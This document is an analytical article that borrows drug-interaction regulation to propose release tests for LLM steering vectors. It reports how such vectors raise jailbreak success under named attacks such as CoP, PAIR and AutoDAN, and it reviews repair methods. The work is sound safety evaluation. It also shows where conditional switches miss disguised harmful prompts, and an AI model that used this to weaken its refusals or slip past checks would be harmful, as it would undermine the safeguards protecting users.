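For most combinations of two new drugs, FDA prefers a factorial trial, which compares people who take drug A, drug B, both drugs, or neither. The last group gets a placebo or the standard treatment. If *y* is the average outcome in each group, the effect of B alone is *y*B − *y*0, and its effect in people who also take A is *y*AB − *y*A. The interaction, measured by addition, is the difference between the two:

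(*y*AB − *y*A) − (*y*B − *y*0)

A trial that compares a drug combination only with a placebo can show that the combination works but not which drug is responsible. FDA's draft guidance *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) highly recommends a randomised factorial trial where feasible. However, it addresses each drug's contribution to the benefit and does not cover how to evaluate the combination's safety. The 2013 guidance covers safety briefly, and suggests that early studies could give people drug A, then drug B, then both, because toxicity may add up.

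A vector does nothing without a model, so a developer can't test all four combinations of model and vector. When one drug in a combination is inactive by itself, FDA has a simpler design that compares the active drug, the combination and the standard treatment. For steering, the three groups would be the unsteered model, the steered model and the usual way of getting the same behaviour, such as asking for JSON in the prompt. The third group would show whether steering is riskier than the alternative the developer already has.

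The full factorial design becomes possible when the second factor is a jailbreak. The jailbreak isn't part of the product, but the product will encounter it. The published results for the JSON vector and the CoP attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat already have this form:

| | Plain requests | CoP attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0% | 77% |
| JSON vector | 11.5% | 88.75% |
| Increase from steering | 11.5 points | 11.75 points |

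The interaction calculated by addition is only 0.25 points, although Bliss independence gives a different result. The two increases in the bottom row matter more for a decision about release and are easier to measure. With groups of equal size and similar variability, the estimate of the interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of steering's average effect. A trial therefore needs four times as many subjects to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size.

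### The QT study

Drug regulators already have a way to check new drugs for one hidden harm. In 2005, ICH adopted guideline E14, which introduced the thorough QT study, after terfenadine and several other drugs had left the market because they could cause an arrhythmia called torsades de pointes. The arrhythmia is so rare that trials before approval may not produce a single case, so the study measures a warning sign, the lengthening of the QT interval. The guideline applies to most new drugs that reach the bloodstream, including those for conditions unrelated to the heart.

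Volunteers typically take the new drug at its usual dose, the new drug at a much higher dose, a placebo and a positive control. The high dose imitates what happens when a second drug or liver disease raises the new drug's concentration in the blood, as ketoconazole did with terfenadine. The positive control is a drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin.

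The new drug passes if, at every time point, the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for its average effect compared with placebo is below 10 milliseconds. The study also has to detect the positive control's effect of about 5 milliseconds. Otherwise, a result near zero could mean either that the drug is harmless or that the measurements were too crude to show an effect. A drug that fails can still reach the market, but the company has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials.

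For fixed combinations that include at least one new drug, the EMA gives QT prolongation as an example of a risk that one drug might increase in another.

The study's most useful feature for steering is that the company must show that any harm is small. An ordinary significance test only checks for evidence of harm, so almost anything will pass if the test is small enough. For example, the JSON vector's 4-point increase under the PAIR attack was not significant on 50 requests. But if the steered and unsteered results are treated as separate samples, the upper end of the one-sided interval is nearly 15 points, so the test could not rule out a larger rise than the same vector caused on plain requests.

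### A proposed protocol

The protocol below is a proposal based on these drug rules and on the steering experiments. Nobody has validated it.

Before running the test, the developer writes down the exact configuration, the prompts, the judge and the largest acceptable increase in harmful answers (the margin). The developer should already have chosen the vector and its strength using different prompts. Otherwise the developer could keep trying vectors on the final test until one passed by luck. If 20 vectors each raise the attack success rate by exactly the margin, a test with a 5% error rate will pass one of them on average.

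The developer then compares these conditions:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No vector | Baseline |
| The vector, as customers will receive it | The product |
| No vector, with a written instruction for the same behaviour | The existing alternative |
| A vector known to weaken refusal slightly | Positive control |
| 19 random vectors of the same size | Comparison for the effect of direction |

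Each condition except the random vectors is tested on harmful requests, both plain and under at least three attacks. One attack could add fixed text to the request, another could assign the model a persona, and a third should search for prompts automatically, as CoP does. The search has to run separately against each condition, because replaying prompts that worked on the unsteered model would miss any that work only on the steered one.

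If the product has one fixed steering strength, the developer should test it at that strength. If customers can choose from a range, the developer should test the highest strength and several others, including negative ones if customers can use them. Interpolating between tested strengths is unsafe because steering affects refusal irregularly, although EMA sometimes lets companies interpolate between tested doses of a fixed drug combination.

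The positive control should be weak. A compliance vector that makes a model answer more than a third of harmful requests would only show that the test can detect a large effect. The developer can lower the vector's strength until it raises harmful answers by two to four percentage points on separate prompts, then check whether the main test detects the increase. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, even if the product appears safe. The control can expose a judge that misses harmful answers hidden behind disclaimers, or a software error that leaves vectors switched off.

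The random vectors serve as a baseline, as they did for Korznikov and colleagues. With 19 random vectors and one real one, the real vector has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst if its direction is no more harmful than a random one. This comparison helps a developer decide what to try next, because if random vectors do just as much harm, another JSON vector of the same size probably won't help. The decision to release the product doesn't depend on the comparison, since a dangerous vector is dangerous even if random ones are just as harmful.

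The developer also measures false refusals on harmless requests that sound harmful, and checks that the vector has its intended effect. Both measurements need hundreds of prompts or more, for the same reason that 100 weren't enough to establish the JSON vector's benefit. Human reviewers should check a sample of the judge's decisions in every condition. A judge that grades ordinary prose accurately may do worse on harmful content in JSON, and an error that affects only one condition would bias the comparison.

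The steered model passes if four things are true:

- The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval for the increase in harmful answers is below the margin, for plain requests and for every attack.
- False refusals also stay within a margin fixed in advance.
- The vector reliably improves the behaviour it is for.
- The test detects the positive control.

### Choosing the margin

The QT margin has some medical basis, because drugs that lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less don't appear to cause torsades. Nobody has comparable evidence about how much real harm a given rise in the attack success rate causes. The two-point margin used in the calculations below is therefore a judgement, much like the default no-effect boundary in M12.

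One margin for all requests would be hard to defend, because a single accurate answer about making a biological weapon could do more damage than many answers about writing a rude letter. For the most dangerous requests, a developer might allow no harmful answers in several thousand attempts, and use the two-point margin for the rest.

The margin also limits only the harm that steering adds. If CoP succeeds on 77% of requests before steering, a vector that leaves the rate at 77% would pass, even though the model would still be easy to jailbreak. The developer needs a separate standard for the unsteered model.

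### How many prompts

Suppose the steered model gives no harmful answers to *n* independent requests. The highest true rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the steered model refuses all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true compliance rate is about 3%, so the result can't establish that the rate is below 2%. Refusing all 400 requests in HarmBench would establish this, because the limit falls to about 0.75%.

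With a two-point margin, if the unsteered model refuses all 400 requests, the steered model can give up to three harmful answers and still pass. The JSON vector produced 46 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. However, a test of this size would also fail many acceptable vectors. A vector with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% would pass only 43% of the time. With 1,600 requests, the limit rises to 22 harmful answers, and the same vector would pass about 94% of the time.

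Under attack, the unsteered model also gives harmful answers, and the comparison becomes noisier. The approximate number of requests is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *V* / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the margin, 1.645 gives a 5% risk of passing a vector whose true effect equals the margin, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing a vector with no effect. *V*, the variability of the comparison, is 2*p*(1 − *p*) if the two models get different requests, where *p* is the attack success rate. If they get the same requests, *V* is the share of requests on which their outcomes differ.

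Testing both models on the same requests is better than using separate sets, because with separate sets one model could by chance get more of the requests that are easy for any attack. When the requests are shared, those on which the models agree cancel out of the comparison. The table gives the number of requests per model for a two-point margin, based on assumed shares of requests on which the models' outcomes differ.

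| Attack success rate | Different requests | Same requests | Assumed share with differing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 606 | 309 | 2% |
| 10% | 2,782 | 773 | 5% |
| 77% | 5,475 | 1,546 | 10% |

Halving the margin to one point quadruples all these numbers. By symmetry, a test large enough to rule out a two-point rise also has about an 80% chance of detecting a positive control that causes a rise of that size.

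The CoP results on Llama-2-7B-Chat show how much pairing can improve precision. If we treat the unsteered and steered results as separate samples, the 11.75-point increase has a 90% interval of 7.4 to 16.1 points. If steering added harmful answers without removing any that CoP had already obtained, pairing would narrow the interval to 9.1 to 14.4 points. The published totals don't show how many requests changed in each direction, so researchers should release the outcome of each request.

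A vector has to pass the test for every attack, so the developer doesn't need to correct for running several tests. But each added test makes a harmless vector more likely to fail overall. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of three tests, and the results are independent, it passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% for each test takes about 2,700 requests per attack instead of 1,546, and raises the chance of passing all three to 86%.

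These numbers refer to different requests. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak prompts came from only 100 harmful requests, with 25 prompts for each. If outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,500 prompts carry about as much information as 431 independent ones:

2,500 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 431

The same problem affects a test set with many rewordings of one question. A developer who needs 2,700 different requests will have to combine several public test sets and remove duplicates.

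### What existing tools can run

Siu and colleagues have published a codebase that could run part of this protocol. It separates steering into computing a direction, selecting the best candidate, and applying it while the model runs. Its tests include plain harmful requests from the public collection SALADBench, with the safety classifier LlamaGuard-4 doing the scoring. A developer could use these requests for the plain-request part of the protocol and the other tests to look for changes in bias, honesty or flattery.

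The developer would have to add the jailbreak attacks, the random vectors and the margins. They would also need a separate test of whether a JSON vector is useful.

The developer shouldn't use the entanglement score to decide whether the product passes, because the score averages over many datasets. If a vector made refusal 11.5 points worse on one dataset and changed nothing on 15 others, entanglement would be √(0.115²/16), or 2.9%, which looks small. The developer needs to examine the refusal result separately.

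### When to test again

Xiong and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes. They advise developers to check that the benefits of steering don't come with "unacceptable increases" in harmful answers, but they don't define an unacceptable increase. They also want developers to test more than refusal, such as privacy leaks, overconfidence and whether the model puts a format instruction ahead of a safety policy.

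The protocol suggests some further reasons to retest:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Vector, layer, strength or steered tokens | The full test |
| Model version or fine-tuning | The full test, with a recalibrated positive control |
| Another vector added | The full test, on the combination |
| System prompt, weight compression or sampling settings | All comparisons of the steered and unsteered models |
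| A new jailbreak becomes public | That attack, on the current product |
| A better judge becomes available | Scoring of stored replies |

New jailbreaks are a reason to retest even if the developer has changed nothing. Similarly, there is reason to retest a medicine when a new drug that affects the enzyme that breaks it down comes onto the market. Switching judges takes much less work, because the developer can rescore the saved replies. But the developer has to rerun any automated attack that used the old judge to guide its search.

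The developer should compare each new version with the unsteered model, not only with the previous steered version, because small increases can accumulate. If each update can pass with an increase of just under two points over the last one, ten updates could add nearly 20 points without failing a test. When the underlying model changes, the developer also needs to compare the new unsteered model with the old one.

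### Is full screening impractical?

The objection from Korznikov and colleagues that comprehensive screening is impractical carries more weight the more configurations a provider offers.

Testing one vector takes a manageable number of replies. Suppose the developer tests each of four conditions with 1,600 plain requests and 2,700 requests under each of three attacks. That makes 38,800 replies. Testing 19 random vectors on 400 plain requests each adds 7,600. Measuring false refusals and usefulness adds another 9,600, with 1,600 prompts for each measure in each of three conditions. The total is 56,000, a little over half the number that Korznikov and colleagues generated for a single set of 1,000 vectors. Automated attacks would multiply the total several times, since they need many replies for each request, but a company that serves a model commercially could still afford them.

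Testing bad vectors would take much less work. The FDA allows adaptive trials that drop a treatment group early when it is clearly doing worse, and a developer can likewise stop testing a vector once it has failed. With a limit of 22 harmful answers in 1,600 plain requests, testing can stop at the 23rd harmful answer. A vector with the JSON vector's rate of 11.5% would reach that point after about 200 requests. Most of the work would therefore go into testing vectors that look safe. Stopping early for failure doesn't make it easier for a dangerous vector to pass.

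A short test is also most misleading for those vectors. Of the 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues tested, 183 didn't produce a harmful answer to any of the 100 requests. Each of those could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 3%. A feature with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers to 100 independent requests.

Testing all 1,000 features on 1,600 plain requests would take at most 1.6 million replies at one strength, which is expensive but possible. Adding attacks and several strengths multiplies that number. Korznikov and colleagues are right that complete testing becomes impossible once customers can combine features, since there are almost 500,000 pairs. A provider that allows any combination can test only a small sample of what its customers might build.

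They are also right if "comprehensive" means finding every harmful request that a steered model will answer, because no finite test can do that for any model, steered or not. The protocol can only show that steering adds less than a stated amount of risk on a stated kind of request. Similarly, the QT study can't show that no patient will ever have an arrhythmia, but it can detect a drug's large effect on the heart before the drug reaches patients.

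## What to do when an interaction is found

FDA approved Roche's mibefradil (Posicor) for high blood pressure and angina in June 1997, and Roche withdrew it in June 1998 because of its interactions. Mibefradil was dangerous mainly as a precipitant. It inhibits CYP3A4 and CYP2D6, so it raised the levels of many other medicines, including some statins, which can destroy muscle tissue at high concentrations. The original label named three drugs that patients should not take with it, including terfenadine. By the time of the withdrawal, the list had grown to more than 25 drugs.

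The FDA accepts that a label can deal with most interactions, but it considered mibefradil's list of interactions too complicated for doctors to follow. The drug also had no special benefit over others for the same conditions. Withdrawal was the last of several options, each of which has a rough counterpart in steering.

| Response to a drug interaction | Counterpart for a steering vector | Evidence |
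|---|---|---|
| Lower the dose | Lower the steering strength | Reduces the harm; nobody has measured the lost benefit in the same tests |
| Monitor the patient | Check replies while the vector is in use | Untested in the main steering experiments |
| Contraindicate the combination | Switch the vector off for some prompts | Tested mostly for adding refusal |
| Use a different molecule | Repair or rebuild the vector | Several methods, tested on small open-weight models |
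| Withdraw the drug | Stop adding the vector | Restores the unsteered model |

A steering vector is easier to withdraw than a drug. Mibefradil kept inhibiting enzymes after the last tablet, so patients could not safely switch directly to some of the alternatives. A developer who stops using a JSON vector can immediately go back to asking for JSON in the prompt.

### Lowering the strength

Lowering the steering strength is a worse solution than lowering the dose of a drug whose level an inhibitor has raised, because lower strength also weakens the effect the developer wanted.

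Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Halving the steering strength from 1 to 0.5 cut the average rise in attack success across these vectors and seven test settings from 10.5 to 5.2 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B, from 17.8 to 8.2 on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 11.0 to 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. On the Qwen models, the rise shrank roughly in proportion to the strength, and the AIM attack's success rate still rose by 17.5 points on Qwen2.5-14B at half strength. They measured the vectors' intended effect only at full strength, so it is unknown how much of that effect remains at half strength.

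### Constrained ablation

Constrained ablation starts from a finished vector and searches for one direction to remove from it. Removing the standard refusal direction undoes only part of the harm, so Li and Kasneci let an optimiser learn the direction instead. If *r* is the learned direction, with length 1, the repaired vector is

*v*\* = *v* − ⟨*v*, *r*⟩*r*

rescaled to the length of the original, so that the method can't succeed simply by making the vector weaker. The optimiser begins with a random *r* and improves it using three sets of prompts:

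- **Refusal of harmful requests.** The prompts are plain or carry one of three fixed jailbreak texts. The optimiser minimises the loss of refusal, which it estimates from the first four tokens of the reply.
- **The intended effect.** On prompts that bring out the trait, the model's next-token probabilities with the repaired vector must stay within a set distance of those with the original vector.
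- **False refusals.** On harmless prompts that sound harmful, typical refusal words must not become more likely than they are without steering.

The loss of refusal is

*L*refusal = Σ *p*(*s*) log [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

summed over refusal words *s* such as "cannot" and averaged over tokens and prompts. Here *p* is a word's probability in the unsteered model and *q* its probability with the repaired vector. If steering makes these words less likely, the loss is positive. If it makes them more likely, the loss is negative, so the optimiser can gain by making the model refuse more than it originally did.

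To enforce the two limits, the optimiser minimises

*L*refusal + *λ*e(*L*effect − *ε*e) + *λ*f(*L*false − *ε*f)

where *ε*e and *ε*f are the largest losses allowed. The weights *λ*e and *λ*f adjust themselves. When the vector breaks a limit, the weight on that limit grows until the optimiser corrects the problem, and when there is room to spare, the weight shrinks. This doesn't guarantee the best possible vector, or even one that meets both limits exactly. A repair takes 90 to 120 minutes on one data-centre processor and uses about 3,700 prompts.

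The table shows attack success rates at a strength of 1. The average covers three vectors, tested on plain requests and under six attacks. The figure in brackets is the worst single combination.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

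The repair also worked against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, three attacks that were not used in the training. On Qwen2.5-14B at a strength of 1.5, the original vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate by 47.7 points, while the repaired vectors raised it by 1.4.

Li and Kasneci state that repaired vectors stay within 5 points of the unsteered model at every strength and under every attack. This is true of averages over the three traits but not of each vector, which matters because a developer ships a single vector. On Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 1.5, the repaired corrigibility vector still added 12.5 points under prefix injection and 10.8 under refusal suppression. That is a large improvement on the original vector, which added more than 47 points under each attack.

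GPT-4o scored how strongly the replies showed each trait. The repaired vectors had 105% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B and 113% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 88% on Qwen2.5-14B, where the figure fell to about 75% when steering towards the trait. The limit on lost effect in the main experiments may have been looser than necessary. With a limit a third as large, the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-14B kept 93% of its effect and still brought attack success below the unsteered rate. With a limit about three times as large, it kept only 40%.

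The results of dropping one of the limits show why the method needs both limits. They are for the corrigibility vector on Llama-3.1-8B and are given as changes from the unsteered model. The trait score runs from 0 to 10.

| Version | Attack success | Trait score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 points | +1.68 | −1.8 points |
| Repaired, both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
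| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, the optimiser reaches the easy solution of making the model refuse almost everything, and a developer who looked only at attack success would choose that version.

All three main traits concern the model's view of itself or its relation to people, so they are a poor guide to formatting. The test closest to JSON used a vector for concise answers on Qwen2.5-7B. The vector raised average attack success by 8.0 points. After repair, the rate was 12.3 points below the unsteered model's, and replies were just as short.

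### Building a safer vector

Xiong and colleagues changed the examples used to produce the vector instead of repairing the vector itself. Their method, STEER-BIND, pairs 50 harmless instructions with compliant replies and 50 harmful prompts with refusals, then extracts the main direction from the mixture. They tried it only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a replacement for their compliance vector.

| | Unsteered | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
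|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Harmful answers, CoP attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 2% | 0% | 1% |

STEER-BIND requires almost no extra resources, but these results don't show that it preserves a useful effect. On 100 harmless prompts, it improved on the unsteered model by only one prompt, and a vector with almost no effect would give similar figures. Gemma-7B-it would be a much better test because it refused 18% of harmless prompts. Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests in their examples, and their vectors still weakened resistance to jailbreaks, which is some evidence against the approach.

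Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, adjust the whole vector by comparing activations. Let *z*(*x*; *v*) be the activation at the last token of prompt *x*, a few layers after the model receives vector *v*. Starting from the original vector *v*₀, the method minimises

‖*z*(*x*A; *v*) − *z*(*x*A; *v*₀)‖² + *λ*‖*z*(*x*B; *v*) − *z*(*x*B; 0)‖²

while keeping the vector's length fixed. On harmless prompts *x*A, the new vector should therefore act like the original, and on harmful prompts *x*B, it should act like no vector at all. It needs only 64 prompts and a few minutes.

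On Qwen2.5-7B, steering with a corrigibility vector raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM lowered it to between 26.6% and 34.1%, depending on which later layer supplied the activations, but the method offers no principled way to choose that layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, every reported OPIUM setting brought the rate below that of the unsteered model. The experiments did not include jailbreaks.

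The two goals can also conflict. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that changes the language of a reply. The steered model's refusals should be in the new language too, but matching the unsteered model on harmful prompts pulls them back towards English. A vector that makes the model reply in JSON could have the same problem, and a refusal in ordinary prose might break a program that expects JSON.

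Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, tested OPIUM with a corrigibility vector on 1,073 harmful requests. As an alternative, they propose replacing part of one layer with a newly trained component that is less sensitive to steering. The table shows the rate of harmful answers.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | OPIUM | Original method on replaced layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4% | 45.9% | 38.9% | 14.5% |
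| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 25.8% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 12.3% |

A repair that works on one model can mostly fail on another. OPIUM undid nearly all of the increase on Llama-3.1-8B but only 20% and 29% of it on the two Gemma models. Yu and colleagues were comparing OPIUM with their own method, and tuning it for Gemma might improve its results.

In drug terms, replacing part of a layer changes the object (the model) instead of the precipitant (the steering vector). The model is then different even when no vector is active, so the developer has to test the changed model as well. Yu and colleagues also trained the replacement for the same trait they tested, so it may not protect against a vector with another purpose.

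### Switching the vector off

A contraindication tells doctors not to combine two drugs in certain patients. Conditional steering similarly restricts a vector to certain prompts. In the version that Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced, a second vector *c* represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful ones. The software measures how closely the model's activation *h* lines up with *c* and applies

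*h′* = *h* + *f* · *αv*

where *f* is 1 if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. A search over layers and thresholds finds the combination that best separates the two kinds of prompt. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model with weak safety training, using the switch to add missing refusals raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while the rate for harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Two other models improved similarly. This resembles raising the dose of a protective medicine that another drug has weakened.

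To protect refusal from a JSON vector, a developer would reverse the switch and leave the vector off when a prompt looks harmful. Lee and colleagues did not test a formatting vector. Siu and colleagues tested a closer case, using vectors against hallucination, but the condition did not fully protect refusal.

The switch helps only when it recognises a harmful prompt. If it caught 95% of plain harmful requests, and the ones it missed were typical, the JSON vector's 11.5-point increase on Llama-2-7B-Chat would shrink to about 0.6 points. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreak texts move harmful requests towards harmless ones in activation space, so under attack the missed requests wouldn't be typical. The prompts most likely to defeat refusal may therefore also be the ones that leave the vector on. Lee and colleagues tested the switch on undisguised harmful requests and everyday instructions,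 which are easy to tell apart.

### Is the safety cost separable?

Li and Kasneci conclude that a vector's harm to safety is "separable" from its benefit, because most of the harm comes from a component that contributes little to the intended effect. Their results show that, for several vectors on three models, another vector has a similar effect and does much less harm, so gaining these benefits does not always require weakening safety.

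It is weaker evidence that the original vector *v* contained a distinct harmful part, because removing one direction and then rescaling can turn *v* into any vector *w* of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away. If *r* is the direction at right angles to *w* in the plane of *v* and *w*, removing *r* from *v* and rescaling gives *w*. For example, suppose *v* points east but a vector pointing north-east scores better on the optimiser's objective. Removing the south-east direction from *v* leaves a vector that points north-east.

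So the optimiser can reach any vector in the half of the space around the original, and the search is closer to OPIUM's than it first appears. Li and Kasneci also found that removing two, four or eight directions worked no better overall than removing one, and took this as a sign that one direction captures the problem. But by the same geometry, removing more directions doesn't make any new vectors reachable, so the comparison can't show how many dimensions the harm has.

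The repair also gives the vectors new effects, besides removing a harmful component. If it only removed that component, attack success would return to the unsteered rate, but on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 24.5% to 15.7%. The repaired power-seeking vector on that model lowered AutoDAN's success rate by 13.5 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 39.6 points at −1.5. A drop in both directions is welcome, but the original vector did not have this effect. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as "tightly entangled" with the intended effect and with appropriate refusal, which fits the damage that followed when they removed a limit.

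A repair doesn't carry over fully to other vectors, either. A sycophancy vector raised attack success by an average of 10.6 points, and removing the average of the directions learned for the three main traits from it only reduced that rise to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's.

A repaired vector is therefore a new vector, as fexofenadine was a new medicine, and it needs the full release test on prompts that the repair did not use. The optimiser measures only a few behaviours, so a repair that limits false refusals and protects one trait could still change many others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured 67 behaviours on three models and found that steering one significantly changed about 22 to 33 others.

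### A proposed label

Drug labels give instructions based on the results of interaction studies. A steering vector could have a similar label for people who build the steered model into a product or choose vectors from a catalogue. The format below is a proposal, not an existing standard. The example uses Li and Kasneci's results for one repaired vector, with changes measured relative to the unsteered model.

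| The label should state | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact configuration | Corrigibility vector, repaired by constrained ablation; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13, every token |
| The measured benefit | Trait score up 1.75 points out of 10 at strength 1 |
| The change in harmful answers, with the worst attack | At strength 1, up to 3.6 points more, under refusal suppression |
| The highest acceptable strength | 1; at 1.5, up to 12.5 points more, under prefix injection |
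| The change in false refusals | 1.8 points fewer on harmless prompts that sound harmful |
| The size of the test | 100 harmful requests, plain and under six attacks |
| Uses without evidence | With a second vector, in an agent, or after fine-tuning |

The limit of 1 is a judgement. Because 100 requests are too few to rule out a small increase, this vector would still need the larger test before release. A complete label would also give confidence intervals, the unsteered model's rates and the date of the last test, since new jailbreaks can make the figures obsolete.

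Mibefradil's label relied on doctors to remember a long list of drugs that shouldn't be combined with it. The company that serves a steered model can enforce many restrictions in software, for instance by rejecting any strength above the limit or any second vector that nobody has tested with the first. If a vector needs so many restrictions that customers can hardly use it, and a written instruction works nearly as well, the developer should withdraw the vector.

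## Detecting interactions after release

A trial can reveal a drug interaction only if enough of its participants take both drugs. Trials before approval typically involve a few thousand people and exclude many of the most vulnerable. That is why many serious reactions become apparent only after approval, according to You Chen, senior researcher on a project described in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study uses AI to cast light on harmful drug-drug interactions* (2024).

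Trials are especially likely to miss harm from rare combinations. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials, 1% of them also take a second drug, and the combination seriously harms 1 in 100 people who take both. Only 30 participants take both, so the trials have a 26% chance of producing even one case. If a million patients later take the new drug and 1% of them also take the second, the combination will harm about 100 of them.

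A release test for a steered model has a similar gap, because it covers only the prompts and attacks that the developer chose.

### Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil

Bayer introduced cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, in 1997 and launched it in the United States in 1998. Statins occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a rapid breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys and be fatal. Some patients also took gemfibrozil, one of the fibrates, another class of drugs for blood lipids.

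The body eliminates cerivastatin only by converting it into other substances. *Dietary Modulation of CYP3A4 and Its Impact on Statins and Antidiabetic Drugs* (2025) describes two main pathways for this conversion. Gemfibrozil inhibits CYP2C8, an enzyme that takes part in both, so the second pathway gives little protection against the interaction.

Bayer had evidence of the interaction within three to four months of cerivastatin's US launch. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises a review of internal company documents, made available through litigation, which showed multiple cases involving the two drugs in that period. Bayer took more than 18 months to add a contraindication to the label, and it withdrew the drug in August 2001.

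According to *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* (2025), 12 of 31 reported deaths among cerivastatin users involved gemfibrozil. Cerivastatin's death rates, based on spontaneous reports, were 16 to 86 times those of other statins. The other 19 deaths suggest that cerivastatin was also dangerous without gemfibrozil. *Chemical Aspects of Human and Environmental Overload with Fluorine* notes that reports of rhabdomyolysis were more common at high doses.

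Only a small percentage of cerivastatin users took gemfibrozil, yet about half of the case reports of rhabdomyolysis came from people taking both drugs. Analysts use signal detection to find this kind of imbalance. Other interactions can take much longer to find. *A screening study of drug-drug interactions in cerivastatin users* (Floyd, Kaspera and colleagues, 2012) reported one with the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel 11 years after cerivastatin was withdrawn.

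### Counting reports

Regulators collect spontaneous reports, which are accounts of suspected side effects in individual patients. The FDA stores them in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Drug companies must send reports to FAERS, while health professionals and patients can choose to (*Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, 2025). The European Union's counterpart is EudraVigilance, and the World Health Organization's VigiBase pools reports from many countries.

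Analysts check whether an event appears unusually often in reports about a particular drug. The example below uses invented numbers for a statin and muscle breakdown.

| | Muscle breakdown | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that mention the statin | *a* = 140 | *b* = 2,060 |
| All other reports | *c* = 2,020 | *d* = 998,980 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the share of reports that describe muscle breakdown in the two rows:

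PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 6.36% / 0.202% = 31.5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead:

ROR = *ad*/*bc* = 33.6

Its 95% confidence interval runs from 28 to 40. *Safety assessment of sapropterin dihydrochloride* (2024) gives typical cutoffs. Both measures need at least three reports of the event. The PRR must also be at least 2, with a chi-square statistic (a test of whether the imbalance could be due to chance) of at least 4. For the ROR, the lower end of the interval must be above 1. This statin easily meets the cutoffs for both measures, but neither result shows whether a second drug is involved.

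To find out, analysts split the reports into four groups. Suppose some patients also took a fibrate.

| Drugs in the report | Muscle breakdown | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin and fibrate | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Statin only | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Fibrate only | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Neither | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The Omega shrinkage measure, which Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007), in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*, proposed, compares the 40 reports with the number expected if the two drugs' effects simply added up. It is the addition rule applied earlier to steering vectors and jailbreaks, with odds in place of rates. The odds are 0.0526 for the statin alone, 0.0204 for the fibrate alone and 0.0020 for neither, so the expected odds for both are

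0.0526 + 0.0204 − 0.0020 = 0.0710

This corresponds to a share of 6.6%, or 13.27 of the 200 reports. Omega is then

Ω = log₂[(40 + 0.5) / (13.27 + 0.5)] = 1.56

An Omega of 0 means that there are as many reports as expected, and each further point doubles the ratio. As *Drug-drug interaction signals between carbonic anhydrase inhibitors and vitamin D preparations* (2026) sets out, a pair counts as a signal if the lower end of the 95% interval is above zero:

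Ω₀₂₅ = Ω − 1.96 / (ln 2 × √40) = 1.56 − 0.45 = 1.11

The two 0.5 terms in the formula for Omega provide the shrinkage, which keeps tiny counts from producing huge ratios. With one report observed and 0.01 expected, the raw ratio would be 100, but Omega would again be 1.56. Its lower limit would be −1.27, so the pair would not count as a signal.

*Drug-drug interaction assessment based on a large-scale spontaneous reporting system* gives figures for liver damage in people taking low-dose methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, with the painkiller acetaminophen. Of 15,488 reports on the pair, 896 involved liver damage, compared with 1,235 expected, and Omega was −0.46. This doesn't mean that the combination protects the liver, because reports on acetaminophen alone probably include many overdoses, a common cause of liver failure, which would inflate the expected number.

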